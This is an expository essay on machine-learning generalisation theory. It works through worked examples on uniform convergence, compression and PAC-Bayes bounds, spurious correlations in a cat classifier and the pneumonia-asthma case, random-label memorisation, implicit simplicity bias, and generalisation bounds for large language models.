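Any rule h for judging mangoes has an empirical error, L_S(h), which is the fraction of the m labelled mangoes in the sample S that it gets wrong. It also has a true risk, L_D(h), which is the probability that it is wrong about a random mango from D, the market the sample came from. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. The shopper can calculate L_S(h), but she wants to know L_D(h).

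The theory connects the two by assuming that old and new examples come independently from the same source. For the cat classifier, this means that new photographs come from the same mixture of pets, owners and cameras as the 8,000 in the training set, and that no photograph affects which one comes next. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

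If the researcher had chosen a classifier before collecting any photographs, estimating its true risk would be like running an opinion poll. Training makes this harder because gradient descent selects a classifier for its success on the same photographs used to estimate its risk. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the eleventh correctly.

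Learning theorists get round this by proving something about every function in the hypothesis class at once. A class has uniform convergence if, given enough examples, L_S(h) is very likely to be close to L_D(h) for all its functions simultaneously. The same number of examples must be enough for every function and every source. The result then covers whichever function training returns.

This generality limits how much the result can help someone understand a model through its training. The result holds whether gradient descent, another update rule or a person working by hand chose the weights. It uses the hypothesis class and the number of examples, and nothing else the researcher knows about her learning method.

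A class has uniform convergence only if its capacity is limited. For classifiers with two labels, the standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line can separate three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, as long as the points are not in a row. No set of four points can be separated in every possible way, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3. A two-label class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and a smaller VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee.

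Capacity need not match the number of weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has one adjustable number, α, and an infinite VC dimension. For ordinary neural networks, capacity and the number of weights are related, and a bound in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of weights to examples.

### The bound for a finite class

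The proof is easiest when the class contains a finite number of functions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) that this covers any network on a real computer. A 64-bit weight has at most 2^64 possible values, so a network with d such weights can compute at most 2^(64d) functions.

We start with one function h, fixed before anyone draws the sample. It is either right or wrong about each example, so L_S(h) is the average of m independent zeros and ones, and the expected value of this average is L_D(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray:

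P(|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

With m = 50,000 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.00009. So an error rate measured on 50,000 examples will almost never differ from the true error rate by more than one percentage point, provided nobody used those examples to choose the function.

Next we consider all |H| functions in the class. The probability that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So

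P(some h in H has a gap above ε) ≤ 2|H|e^(−2mε²)

Finally, we call the right-hand side δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

The probability refers to the random draw of training examples. With δ = 0.05, at most one training set in 20 would be so unrepresentative that some function in the class exceeds the cap. The researcher has only one training set, and she cannot tell from the theorem whether it is one of these.

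A network with a million 32-bit weights gives a class of up to 2^32,000,000 functions, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05 again, the cap is about 14.9. Two error rates can never differ by more than 1, so this bound is vacuous. The researcher would need 1.1 billion examples to lower the cap to 0.1.

If 1,000 bits are enough to specify any function in a class, the class has at most 2^1000 members, so ln|H| is at most about 693 and the cap is about 0.083. If a model from this class is wrong on 2% of the training examples, its true risk is at most about 10.3%, unless the sample was unlucky.

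*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets this contrast as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. Suppose someone had assigned the 50,000 labels by tossing a coin. The tosses could have come out in 2^50,000 ways, and the 2^1000 functions with 1,000-bit descriptions can match only a tiny fraction of them. If one of these functions fits the labels anyway, chance is a very poor explanation, and the labels probably follow a pattern that the function captures. The network's million weights have far more possible settings than there are ways to label the examples, so counting settings cannot rule out that the network has memorised its labels.

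### A figure for one trained model

The finite-class bound gives every function in the class the same cap. To get a figure for one trained model, the researcher can give each possible function h a weight P(h) in advance, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights form a prior. She then repeats the proof, but instead of dividing the failure probability δ equally among the functions, she gives each one the share P(h)δ. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

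L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

This version has ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ) because it only limits how much worse the model can be on new data, not how much better.

She must choose the prior without looking at the training data. Otherwise she could give the trained model a weight of 1 after training, and the term ln(1/P(h)) would be zero even for a model that had memorised every label. Apart from this, she can choose any prior. Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the prior does not have to be correct or to have played any part in training, and that a badly chosen prior only makes the bound loose.

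Wilson prefers a prior that favours models with short descriptions. To apply the theorem with this prior, a researcher trains a network with any update rule, then puts its training error and the size of the file that stores it into the bound. If the file has C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the second term accounts for marking where the description ends. With 50,000 examples, the bound passes 1 once the file is larger than about 18 kilobytes, and the million 32-bit weights take up 4 megabytes.

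The bound is therefore useful only if someone can compress the network a great deal without spoiling its accuracy. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, do much of this compression during training. They start from random weights and let training move them only along a limited number of random directions fixed in advance, so a short list of numbers determines all the weights, however many there are. They round each number to one of a few values and use shorter codes for the more common values.

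By their formula, a list of 450 numbers, each taking one of four values, would need at most 900 bits, plus 102 bits to record the values and their frequencies. The cap for 50,000 examples would then be about 0.084, even if the network had a million weights.

PAC-Bayes bounds save more bits by not insisting on one exact setting of the weights. The researcher describes a whole collection of good models, with a distribution Q that gives the chance of picking each one. In place of ln(1/P(h)), the bound contains KL(Q‖P), a measure of how far Q has moved from the prior P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true risk of models picked from Q exceeds their average training error by at most

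√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1))

Suppose the prior P gives equal weight to 2^1000 functions, and 2^200 of them fit the data equally well. If Q gives equal weight to those 2^200, KL(Q‖P) corresponds to 800 bits instead of 1,000, because the other 200 bits were needed only to single out one of the functions that fit. The cap for 50,000 examples falls to about 0.076.

In both cases, the guarantee may not cover the model that the researcher started with. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error over Q, so some models in the collection can be considerably worse. With compression, the guarantee applies to the compressed network, as stated in the main theorem of *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018). *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) likewise derives a bound for the networks that a compression algorithm produces. If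 the original cat classifier and its compressed version disagree about some photographs, a bound on the compressed version's errors does not automatically apply to the original.

These figures also require more than knowledge of the learning method, because someone has to train the model, count its errors and compress it. Anyone who does this can get a better figure from an ordinary test. The researcher with the cat classifier set aside 2,000 photographs that had no influence on its weights. For those photographs the model is a single fixed function, so |H| = 1 and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.03. The model was wrong on 5% of them, so its true risk is probably no more than 8%. The finite-class bound for its 102,500 weights and 8,000 training photographs gives a margin of about 11.9, at 32 bits per weight.

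Lotfi and colleagues found something similar with PAC-Bayes bounds whose priors use part of the training data. Simply testing the prior on the rest of the data gave figures that matched or beat earlier bounds of this sort. They conclude that priors chosen without any data are more informative about why networks generalise. This gives some support to the middle claim, and experiments are needed to find out whether such bounds are tight enough for real networks. But a researcher who wants to know how often one particular model makes mistakes should test it.

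A model with a short description may still do something complicated, because the length of a description depends on the language. Before seeing any data, the researcher could invent a code in which one bizarre network, with a million arbitrary weights, has a name one bit long. If this network happened to fit her data, which is unlikely, its bound would be excellent, but she would have no idea how it worked. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about classes, since a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions and the guarantees still apply to it. The guarantees hold because few functions can have short descriptions in any one language, whatever those functions compute.

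### Two classifiers with the same guarantee

Suppose that, in the source of the photographs, 95% of the cats are lying on dark sofas and 95% of the dogs are standing against a bright sky. One classifier uses the animal's shape and is wrong about the 5% of animals in awkward poses. Another uses only the edges of the picture, answering "cat" if they are dark and "dog" if they are bright, and is also right 95% of the time. If the two belong to the same hypothesis class and make equally many training errors, the finite-class bound is the same for both, and so is the compression bound if their files are also the same size.

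If their errors are independent, the classifiers are both right on 90.25% of photographs and both wrong on 0.25%. They disagree on the remaining 9.5%, or 190 photographs out of 2,000. The same guarantee applies to both, so it does not show how they differ on these photographs or on altered ones. If someone cuts a cat out of its picture and pastes it against a bright sky, only the background classifier will change its answer.

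Now suppose someone photographs the animals in a studio and chooses each background at random. The shape classifier is still right 95% of the time, but the background classifier falls to 50%, no better than chance. This does not contradict the theorem, because the studio photographs come from a new source and the guarantee covered only the old one.

The background classifier may even look better because its bound is tighter. It needs only a brightness threshold for the picture's edges and a note of which side means "dog". With 256 brightness levels there are only 512 such rules, and with 8,000 training photographs their cap is 0.025. If the shape classifier comes from a class in which each classifier takes 1,000 bits to specify, its cap is 0.21. Both classifiers are wrong on 5% of the training photographs, so the true risk is guaranteed to be at most 7.5% for the background classifier and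 about 26% for the shape classifier. Both guarantees are correct for the original source, but a person who took a tight bound as a sign of sound reasoning would choose the background classifier, which ignores the animal.

### What "worst case" covers

Räz and Beisbart argue that if a network provably generalises well even in the worst case, it probably does not rely on spurious correlations (those that mislead us about causes), at least for the most part. An upper bound on the network's generalisation error shows how well it does in the worst case. Networks without such a bound, they argue, probably include some that exploit spurious correlations.

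The background classifier is a counterexample. Its bound is a worst-case guarantee in the sense that it holds for every possible source D, as in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's definition of uniform convergence. But the training examples and the new ones both come from the same D. If cats tend to lie on sofas in D, they will do so in the new photographs too, and a model that relies on sofas will still do well.

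The claim holds for coincidences in the sample. Suppose that most of the cats in the 8,000 training photographs happen to have a dark pixel in the bottom left corner, although such pixels are no more common in photographs of cats than of dogs in the source as a whole. A model that relied on the pixel would have a low training error and a high true risk, and a tight bound makes this combination very unlikely. However, the bound does not help with the failures that worry Räz and Beisbart, in which a correlation holds throughout the source but is misleading about causes.

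They also worry about models that do well overall but badly on some important group. A low true risk does not rule this out either, because true risk is an average over the source. If 3% of the photographs show greyhounds, a classifier with a true risk of 5% could misclassify every greyhound.

### Which model learned the asthma rule

Räz and Beisbart illustrate their argument with the pneumonia case, which Lipton also used, as an example of a neural network that predicts well for the wrong reasons. The original account is *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, a project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

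The neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived.

However, a less accurate system that produced readable rules was the first to reveal the link between asthma and a lower risk of death. Asthmatics usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk. Logistic regression learned the pattern too, and the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

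Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural networks had learned the rule, but nobody found it in them. They wrote that if the rule-based system had learned it, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". Caruana's later accounts are more cautious. Caruana is "pretty sure" in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) and says "probably" in the slides for another talk that year.

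The inference is a good one, because other models had found the pattern in the data and a network that reduces its errors will tend to use any pattern that helps. But the network might have learned something more complicated, such as a lower risk for asthmatics of a certain age. The project rejected the networks because their opacity made it hard to know what other problems they contained. Nobody knew why the networks succeeded, although they are the usual example of success for bad reasons.

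It also shows how hard it is to think of such problems in advance. The doctors could explain the asthma rule once they had seen it, but the rule-based system happened not to learn similar rules about other conditions. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model that adds up separate contributions from each patient feature and from some pairs of features. It again assigned a lower risk to asthmatics, and also to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana believes that the old neural network had learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody had thought of this in the 1990s.

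A generalisation bound would not have helped. The later study used 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. For a model that predicts who will die, a test of that size gives an error rate that is probably within about 2 percentage points of the truth. This would hold whether or not the model had the asthma rule, and the rule would make the predictions more accurate as long as hospitals kept sending asthmatics to intensive care.

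According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), the later model was highly accurate on its test set but would probably underestimate the danger to an untreated asthmatic. The test result would no longer apply once a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, because the death rate among asthmatics could then change.

Caruana adds that whether the model is correct depends on its use. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the asthma rule, because it improves the forecasts. A hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it. Both could use the same model, with the same guarantee. A theorem about the source of the records therefore cannot establish that the model relies only on suitable patterns, because the insurer and the hospital need different ones.

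### Bounds for a changed source

The best reply is that a theorem does not have to assume a single source. Let D be the old source and D′ the new one, and define the distance between them as the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any event. "The model is wrong" is an event, so

L_D′(h) ≤ L_D(h) + distance(D, D′)

If the studio changes only the backgrounds, the distance is 0.45, because the proportions of cats with dark backgrounds and dogs with bright ones both fall from 95% to 50%. The bound is again the same for both classifiers: 5% + 45% = 50%. This equals the background classifier's actual error but is ten times the shape classifier's.

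Other bounds use disagreements between classifiers, which people can count on new photographs without labelling them. These bounds assume that some classifier in the class does well on both sources, as the shape classifier does here with 5% errors on each. They add the model's error on the old photographs, the good classifier's errors on both sources, and the largest change between the sources in how often any two classifiers in the class disagree. The shape and background classifiers disagree about 9.5% of the old photographs and 50% of the studio ones, a change of 40.5 points. The cap is therefore at least 5% + 10% + 40.5% = 55.5%, again the same for both classifiers.

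The researcher can distinguish the two classifiers if she knows how the mixture of photographs will change. Cats with bright backgrounds and dogs with dark ones will become ten times as common, so she can count each error on such a photograph ten times, and each error on the other photographs about half as much. The weighted error on the old test photographs then estimates the error in the studio. It will be near 5% for the shape classifier and near 50% for the background classifier, whose mistakes are all on the rare combinations. This estimate is less precise than the unweighted one because a few photographs have large weights. With 2,000 test photographs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 30 percentage points instead of 3.

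Under assumptions like these, a version of Räz and Beisbart's claim is true. A classifier that uses only the background will be wrong half the time in the studio. If a theorem guarantees that some other classifier will be wrong there at most 40% of the time, that classifier must be using something besides the background, and this is information about how one particular model works. But the researcher had to think of backgrounds first, and the guarantee would not rule out a classifier that relies on collars. Once she suspects the background, she could also change it in a few photographs and see whether the model's answers change.

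Data from many sources would help, but the guarantee would cover only the model's average error across them. In one of their exercises, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David let every training example come from a different source. They ask the reader to prove that a function from a finite class that fits all the examples probably has a low error on the average of the sources. A model with an average error of 5% across 20 equally large hospitals could still be wrong about every patient in one of them.

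The pneumonia case is harder than the studio case because the right answer changes along with the mixture of patients. An asthmatic whom the hospital sends home can have exactly the same age, pulse and blood tests as one who goes to intensive care, but a much higher chance of dying. Reweighting the old records can't show how much higher. The researchers could add each patient's treatment to the record, but they would then need data on asthmatics who went without intensive care, and there were very few. Collecting that data would require withholding treatment and counting the deaths, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care for the sake of better data is usually unethical.

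## Experiments on whether theory explains why networks generalise

The finite-class bound for the cat classifier is correct but vacuous, so it doesn't explain why the classifier does well on new photographs. According to the middle claim, some other theory explains this success for networks of this kind in general. Researchers have tested the claim mainly by changing one part of a learning method and checking whether a proposed explanation still fits the results.

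### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on photographs with random labels. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. A network with about 1.6 million weights fitted all 50,000 random labels, but it classified only 9.78% of new photographs correctly, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network again fitted every training photograph, but it classified 85.75% of new ones correctly.

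Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task. Networks could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise, and they began to do so sooner than with randomly labelled photographs, perhaps because two images of noise differ from each other more than two photographs of cats do.

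Memorising does not take an enormous network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one middle layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. Their construction gives each photograph a score, a weighted sum of its brightness values, chosen so that no two photographs have the same score. It then orders the photographs from lowest score to highest and assigns each one a neuron that outputs zero for every photograph with a lower score. Setting the first neuron's output weight gives the first photograph the right label, setting the second neuron's then corrects the second label without changing the first, and so on. For 8,000 photographs of 1,024 pixels, this takes 17,024 weights. The cat classifier has six times as many weights, though it has only 100 neurons and the construction needs 8,000.

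The experiment rules out explanations that depend only on the hypothesis class, the update rule and the number of examples. These were the same for true and random labels, but the gap between training and test error was about 14 percentage points with the true labels and about 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on these three things must cover both gaps, so it can't fall much below 90 points. Bounds based on the VC dimension have this problem. So do bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

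Even if gradient descent reaches only a small part of the hypothesis class, that part is not simple either, because it includes networks that fit random labels almost perfectly, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out.

Another possible explanation was regularisation, meaning methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Zhang and colleagues switched off random cropping of the photographs and weight decay, which penalises large weights. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, where they also switched off dropout, it fell from 77.84% to 59.80%. That is a large loss, but random guessing would score 0.1%. Regularisation therefore helps, but it is not the main reason that networks generalise. Architecture made more difference on CIFAR-10, where a plain network of fully connected layers, with slightly more weights and no regularisation,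 reached only 52.39%.

### Larger models and the limits of uniform convergence

Classical advice was to choose a model large enough to capture the pattern in the data but too small to fit the noise. Error on new data was expected to fall and then rise as a model grew. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues (2019) enlarged models past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit every training example. Error on new data peaked near the threshold and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. In one experiment with 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the peak came when the model had about as many features as there were training images. They found the same pattern in small neural networks and in collections of decision trees.

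Wilson traces double descent to work from 1989 and reproduces it in a linear model, so it is neither new nor specific to neural networks. Some of the evidence for it is also open to dispute. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Curth and others, who measured capacity by the effective number of parameters and recovered the classical curve for several of the procedures. The reanalysis did not cover deep learning.

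A network that fits noisy data perfectly cannot have a small gap between its training error and its true risk. Suppose that, because of labelling errors in the source, even the best possible classifier disagrees with 10% of the labels. A network that fits all its training labels then has a gap of at least 10 points, however much data it is trained on. Yet the network may be nearly as good as possible, with a true risk of perhaps 12%. Uniform convergence would require the gap to shrink towards zero as the data grew, so it cannot explain why such a network generalises.

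Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter (2019) examined the natural repair of requiring uniform convergence only for the models that gradient descent returns. They constructed cases in which all these models have very low true risk but the bound is still nearly 1.

An invented version of the cat classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the source produces every photograph and its mirror image equally often, and the supply of possible photographs is practically unlimited. Training always returns a classifier that is right about everything except the mirror images of its own training photographs. Its true risk is almost zero, because those 8,000 images will hardly ever come up. But the mirror images could just as easily have been the training set, and the classifier is wrong about every one of them. Uniform convergence has to cover all the classifiers that training could return at once, so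 it fails here even though none of them is bad. Only this method of proof fails, and a different kind of theorem could still explain why such classifiers succeed.

### Implicit bias in two weights

Many settings of the weights can fit the same data, and the newer explanations are about which of them training tends to reach. The smallest example has one data point and two weights. The input is (1, 2), the correct output is 5, and the model computes w₁ + 2w₂. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all give the correct output, as do infinitely many others.

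With squared error, the slope of the loss is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2). This is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent from (0, 0) can only move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75). Each step halves the remaining error. The weights approach (1, 2) and never come near (5, 0).

Of all the solutions, (1, 2) is the closest to zero. The squares of its weights add up to 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). The square root of this sum is called the norm. All the solutions have the same loss, so the preference for a small norm comes from the training procedure. Such a tendency to pick some of the models that fit the data over others, when the loss function doesn't distinguish between them, is called an implicit bias. The bias affects predictions. For the new input (2, 1), the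 weights (1, 2) give 4 and the weights (5, 0) give 10. The bias also depends on where training starts. From (4, 0), the same rule leads to (4.2, 0.4).

The argument extends to linear models with any number of weights. If training starts from zero, the weights remain a combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the labels. Zhang and colleagues solved directly for a combination of this kind on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2% without regularisation.

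A preference for small norms can also produce double descent. Suppose the correct output is always 1. Two training examples have the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), but the second has the mistaken label 1.2. A model that uses only the first number in each input, which is always 1, learns to return 1.1 for every input. A model that uses both numbers can fit the two labels only with the weights (−1, 2), and it returns 5 for the new input (1, 3). Now we add a third number to each input, irrelevant to the correct output, that is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. Many sets of weights now fit both labels, and the one with the smallest norm is about (0.49, 0.51, 0.15). It returns about 2 for the new input (1, 3, 0). The error on the new input therefore rises from 0.1 to 4 and then falls to about 1, because the third weight absorbs most of the mistake in the label.

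However, the size of the norm is a poor guide to which of two models will generalise better. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the digits with a wavelet transform, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, while its test error halved. To look for better guides, Yiding Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings and compared over 40 measures of complexity with the networks' generalisation gaps. Many measures based on norms predicted the gap badly, and some tended to be larger for networks with smaller gaps. Measures of flatness, which concern how far the weights can move before the training loss rises, predicted it better. Wilson's explanation is that weights that can move without raising the loss much need less precision, so the network has a shorter description.

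### Is the bias towards simple functions?

Wilson argues that networks generalise because they combine a very flexible hypothesis class with a preference for simple functions. He illustrates this with a polynomial that includes powers of x up to 150 and a loss function that penalises the coefficients of high powers much more than those of low powers. The polynomial fits a straight line to data that lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise. It therefore reproduces both parts of the random-label result, though few people would call it mysterious. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method with a preference for smooth functions, also reproduces the results for CIFAR-10 with partly random labels.

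Compression bounds can distinguish a network that learned from one that memorised. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that fits them almost certainly has no shorter description. The compression formula then bounds its error rate on new data at about 107%, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. For a network with millions of weights trained on the true labels, Wilson reports a bound of 16.6% at 95% probability, compared with the 90% error rate of guessing. This is good evidence for the middle claim, although Lotfi and colleagues had trained the network to be compressible.

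Such a bound does not show why training finds compressible networks. Wilson doubts that the biases of gradient descent are necessary, though many people credit them. He cites an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found a setting with a low loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained in the usual way. Perhaps simple solutions occupy more of the space of possible weights. Guessing is too slow for large networks, so it is uncertain how far the result extends. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

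The most direct test of the idea is to weaken the preference and see whether generalisation suffers. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using networks that answer yes or no to inputs of seven binary digits. There are 128 such inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes a function completely, and there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of each string with a method related to the one behind zip files. They then set a network's weights at random 100 million times, without training, and recorded which function the network computed each time.

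Simple functions were far more common than complex ones. The researchers could weaken this preference for simple functions by increasing the spread of the random weights, without changing the architecture. They trained networks with strong and weak preferences until the networks fitted 64 of the inputs, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weak preference made many more mistakes when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

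A moderate preference for simple functions is not enough, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability near 2^(−K), the two cancel, and a random network is about as likely to be simple as complex. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 are together about a trillion times more likely than those of complexity 20. In the networks with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that they dominated anyway.

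Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the functions learned in training would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m, which is about 1 in 850 for an error of 10% and 64 examples. They combined this probability with how often each level of complexity occurs before training. The prediction matched the main features of the complexities they found in about 1,000 training runs, across several targets and training-set sizes.

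This is the strongest evidence here that a preference for simplicity causes generalisation, because the researchers changed the preference and predicted the effect. The networks were tiny, though. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a wider spread of starting weights also led to more errors, but the researchers could not calculate predictions for networks that large. They also distinguish why networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others. Their theory addresses the first question and leaves differences such as the one between 52% and 86% on CIFAR-10 mostly unexplained.

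### Simple classes and simple models

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind leave out a step. In classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a class of models to a small generalisation gap. In the newer accounts, simplicity is a property of an individual model, such as a low norm, smoothness or a short description, and they know of no comparable theorem for it. They suspect that the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

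Part of the problem is that a model's norm depends on the units of its inputs, much as the length of a description depends on the language. In the example with two weights, suppose someone changes the units of the second number, so that the input (1, 2) becomes (1, 0.2). The input still describes the same thing, but the solution with the smallest norm is now about (4.8, 1.0). For the new input, which was (2, 1) and is now (2, 0.1), this solution returns 9.7 instead of 4. A preference for low norms therefore favours different solutions in different units, and anyone who uses it to explain generalisation must also explain why the chosen units suit the problem.

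Compression bounds are theorems about individual models, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that they are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen language, which depends on the data. That seems right, but the bounds are still useful. Once someone has found a short network that fits 50,000 photographs, the guarantee requires no further assumption that the world is simple. It does not explain why such a network exists for real labels when none exists for random ones. Mingard and colleagues accept that half of the explanation must come from the data, since their networks failed on complex targets.

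Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to fill the gap. One is to assume that the world itself is simple, as the philosopher Eddy Chen does in proposing that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. But if our evidence for this assumption is that machine learning works, we can't use the assumption to explain why machine learning works. Another is to say that people make the data simple by how they collect and sort them. This is plausible for a curated set of photographs but less so for text scraped from the internet, which people do little more than identify as language.

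The third is to look for structure in one kind of data at a time. This means giving up on a general principle, but there are reasons to think that is necessary. Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of common networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables.

### Structure in photographs

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, develop the third approach for images. Classical theory allows any source of data, including sources that almost no method could learn from. Photographs are much more orderly than that. Brightness usually changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, and few pictures show something halfway between a cat and a dog.

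Photographs also have similar statistics at different scales. Batterman and Woodward cite a study by Ruderman and Bialek, who photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and measured how much of the variation in brightness came from broad patches and how much from fine detail. The strength of detail that repeats k times over a given distance followed the rule A/k^(2−η), where A and η are constants. If η is zero, making the detail twice as fine divides its strength by four, whether one starts with whole trees or with leaves.

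According to Batterman and Woodward, a preference for low-norm functions works on images because such functions suit the mixture of smooth areas and sharp edges that images contain. They also argue that networks use relations among three or more pixels, which can help distinguish one class from another. If so, networks of the same design should do worse on data without these features, and Batterman and Woodward say they do.

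The structure of the data cannot be the whole explanation, because the convolutional network in the CIFAR-10 experiment did better than the fully connected one after learning from the same photographs. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels. The cat classifier is fully connected, so it can use correlations between pixels but has no built-in preference for patterns in neighbouring ones. If the researcher scrambled the pixels of all her photographs in the same way, her chances of training a good classifier would be unchanged. An explanation of why a network generalises therefore has to identify particular features of the data that its architecture can exploit.

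### Bounds for language models

A language model could in principle predict its training text by memorising it, so the same question arises at a much larger scale. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) bounded a model's prediction error on new documents, measured in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, the error is 3 bits. Guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens would give an error of about 15 bits, so a bound above that is vacuous. They also bounded how often the model's top choice for the next token is wrong.

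The loss has no upper limit if a model can give the correct token a probability near zero, so they capped it by mixing a little random guessing into every prediction. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with more than 800 million weights, and the bounds improved as the models grew. However, the bounds held only for heavily compressed models, which wrote ungrammatical text according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024).

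The 2024 work covers models that people use, including some as large as Meta's LLaMA2-70B. It counts each token as an example, whereas the earlier work counted whole documents. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent examples, with Azuma's, which allows each token to depend on those before it. With the 1.2 trillion tokens of the Amber dataset, rounding each weight of a finished model to between two and four bits is enough to give a non-vacuous generalisation bound.

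At two bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 billion bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 10% random guessing mixed into each prediction, the formula caps the gap at about 3.6 bits per token. This bound is far from vacuous, but it is loose, because it allows the typical probability of the correct token to be about 12 times lower on other text than on the measured text.

The guarantee also applies only to contexts that already occur in the dataset. It limits the average loss if the next token in each of those contexts were drawn again. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are possible even in a fixed context, so a model could not do well merely by remembering the one that occurred. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, and found a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks. But these models differ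 mainly in size, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate with accuracy.

The chat versions of the LLaMA models had looser guarantees than the originals, because training them for dialogue made them worse at predicting ordinary text. Someone who wanted a helpful assistant would probably still choose a chat version.

Another of their experiments is more informative about what models learn. As they compressed a model further, it lost its ability to recall memorised facts faster than its ability to recognise structured patterns, as one would expect if patterns have short descriptions and isolated facts do not. Wilson adds that a later bound by Finzi and colleagues (2025) can describe the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of training text.

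### What a complete explanation would tell us about one model

If this research succeeded completely, a theory would predict the average error on new data and the mixture of functions that training returns, for any architecture, data source and update rule. The researcher with the cat classifier would then know why it had not simply memorised her 8,000 photographs, and what would have happened with random labels, fewer photographs or larger starting weights. These are real explanations, and they would satisfy the middle claim.

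She might even learn something about what her classifier responds to. If she knew that her cats mostly lay on dark sofas and her dogs stood against a bright sky, a theory of simplicity bias would give her a reason to suspect, before she looked inside the network, that it used the simple rule of telling them apart by the brightness of the background. But she would need a measure of simplicity that matched the network's biases, since a rule that is short in English may be hard for a network to compute.

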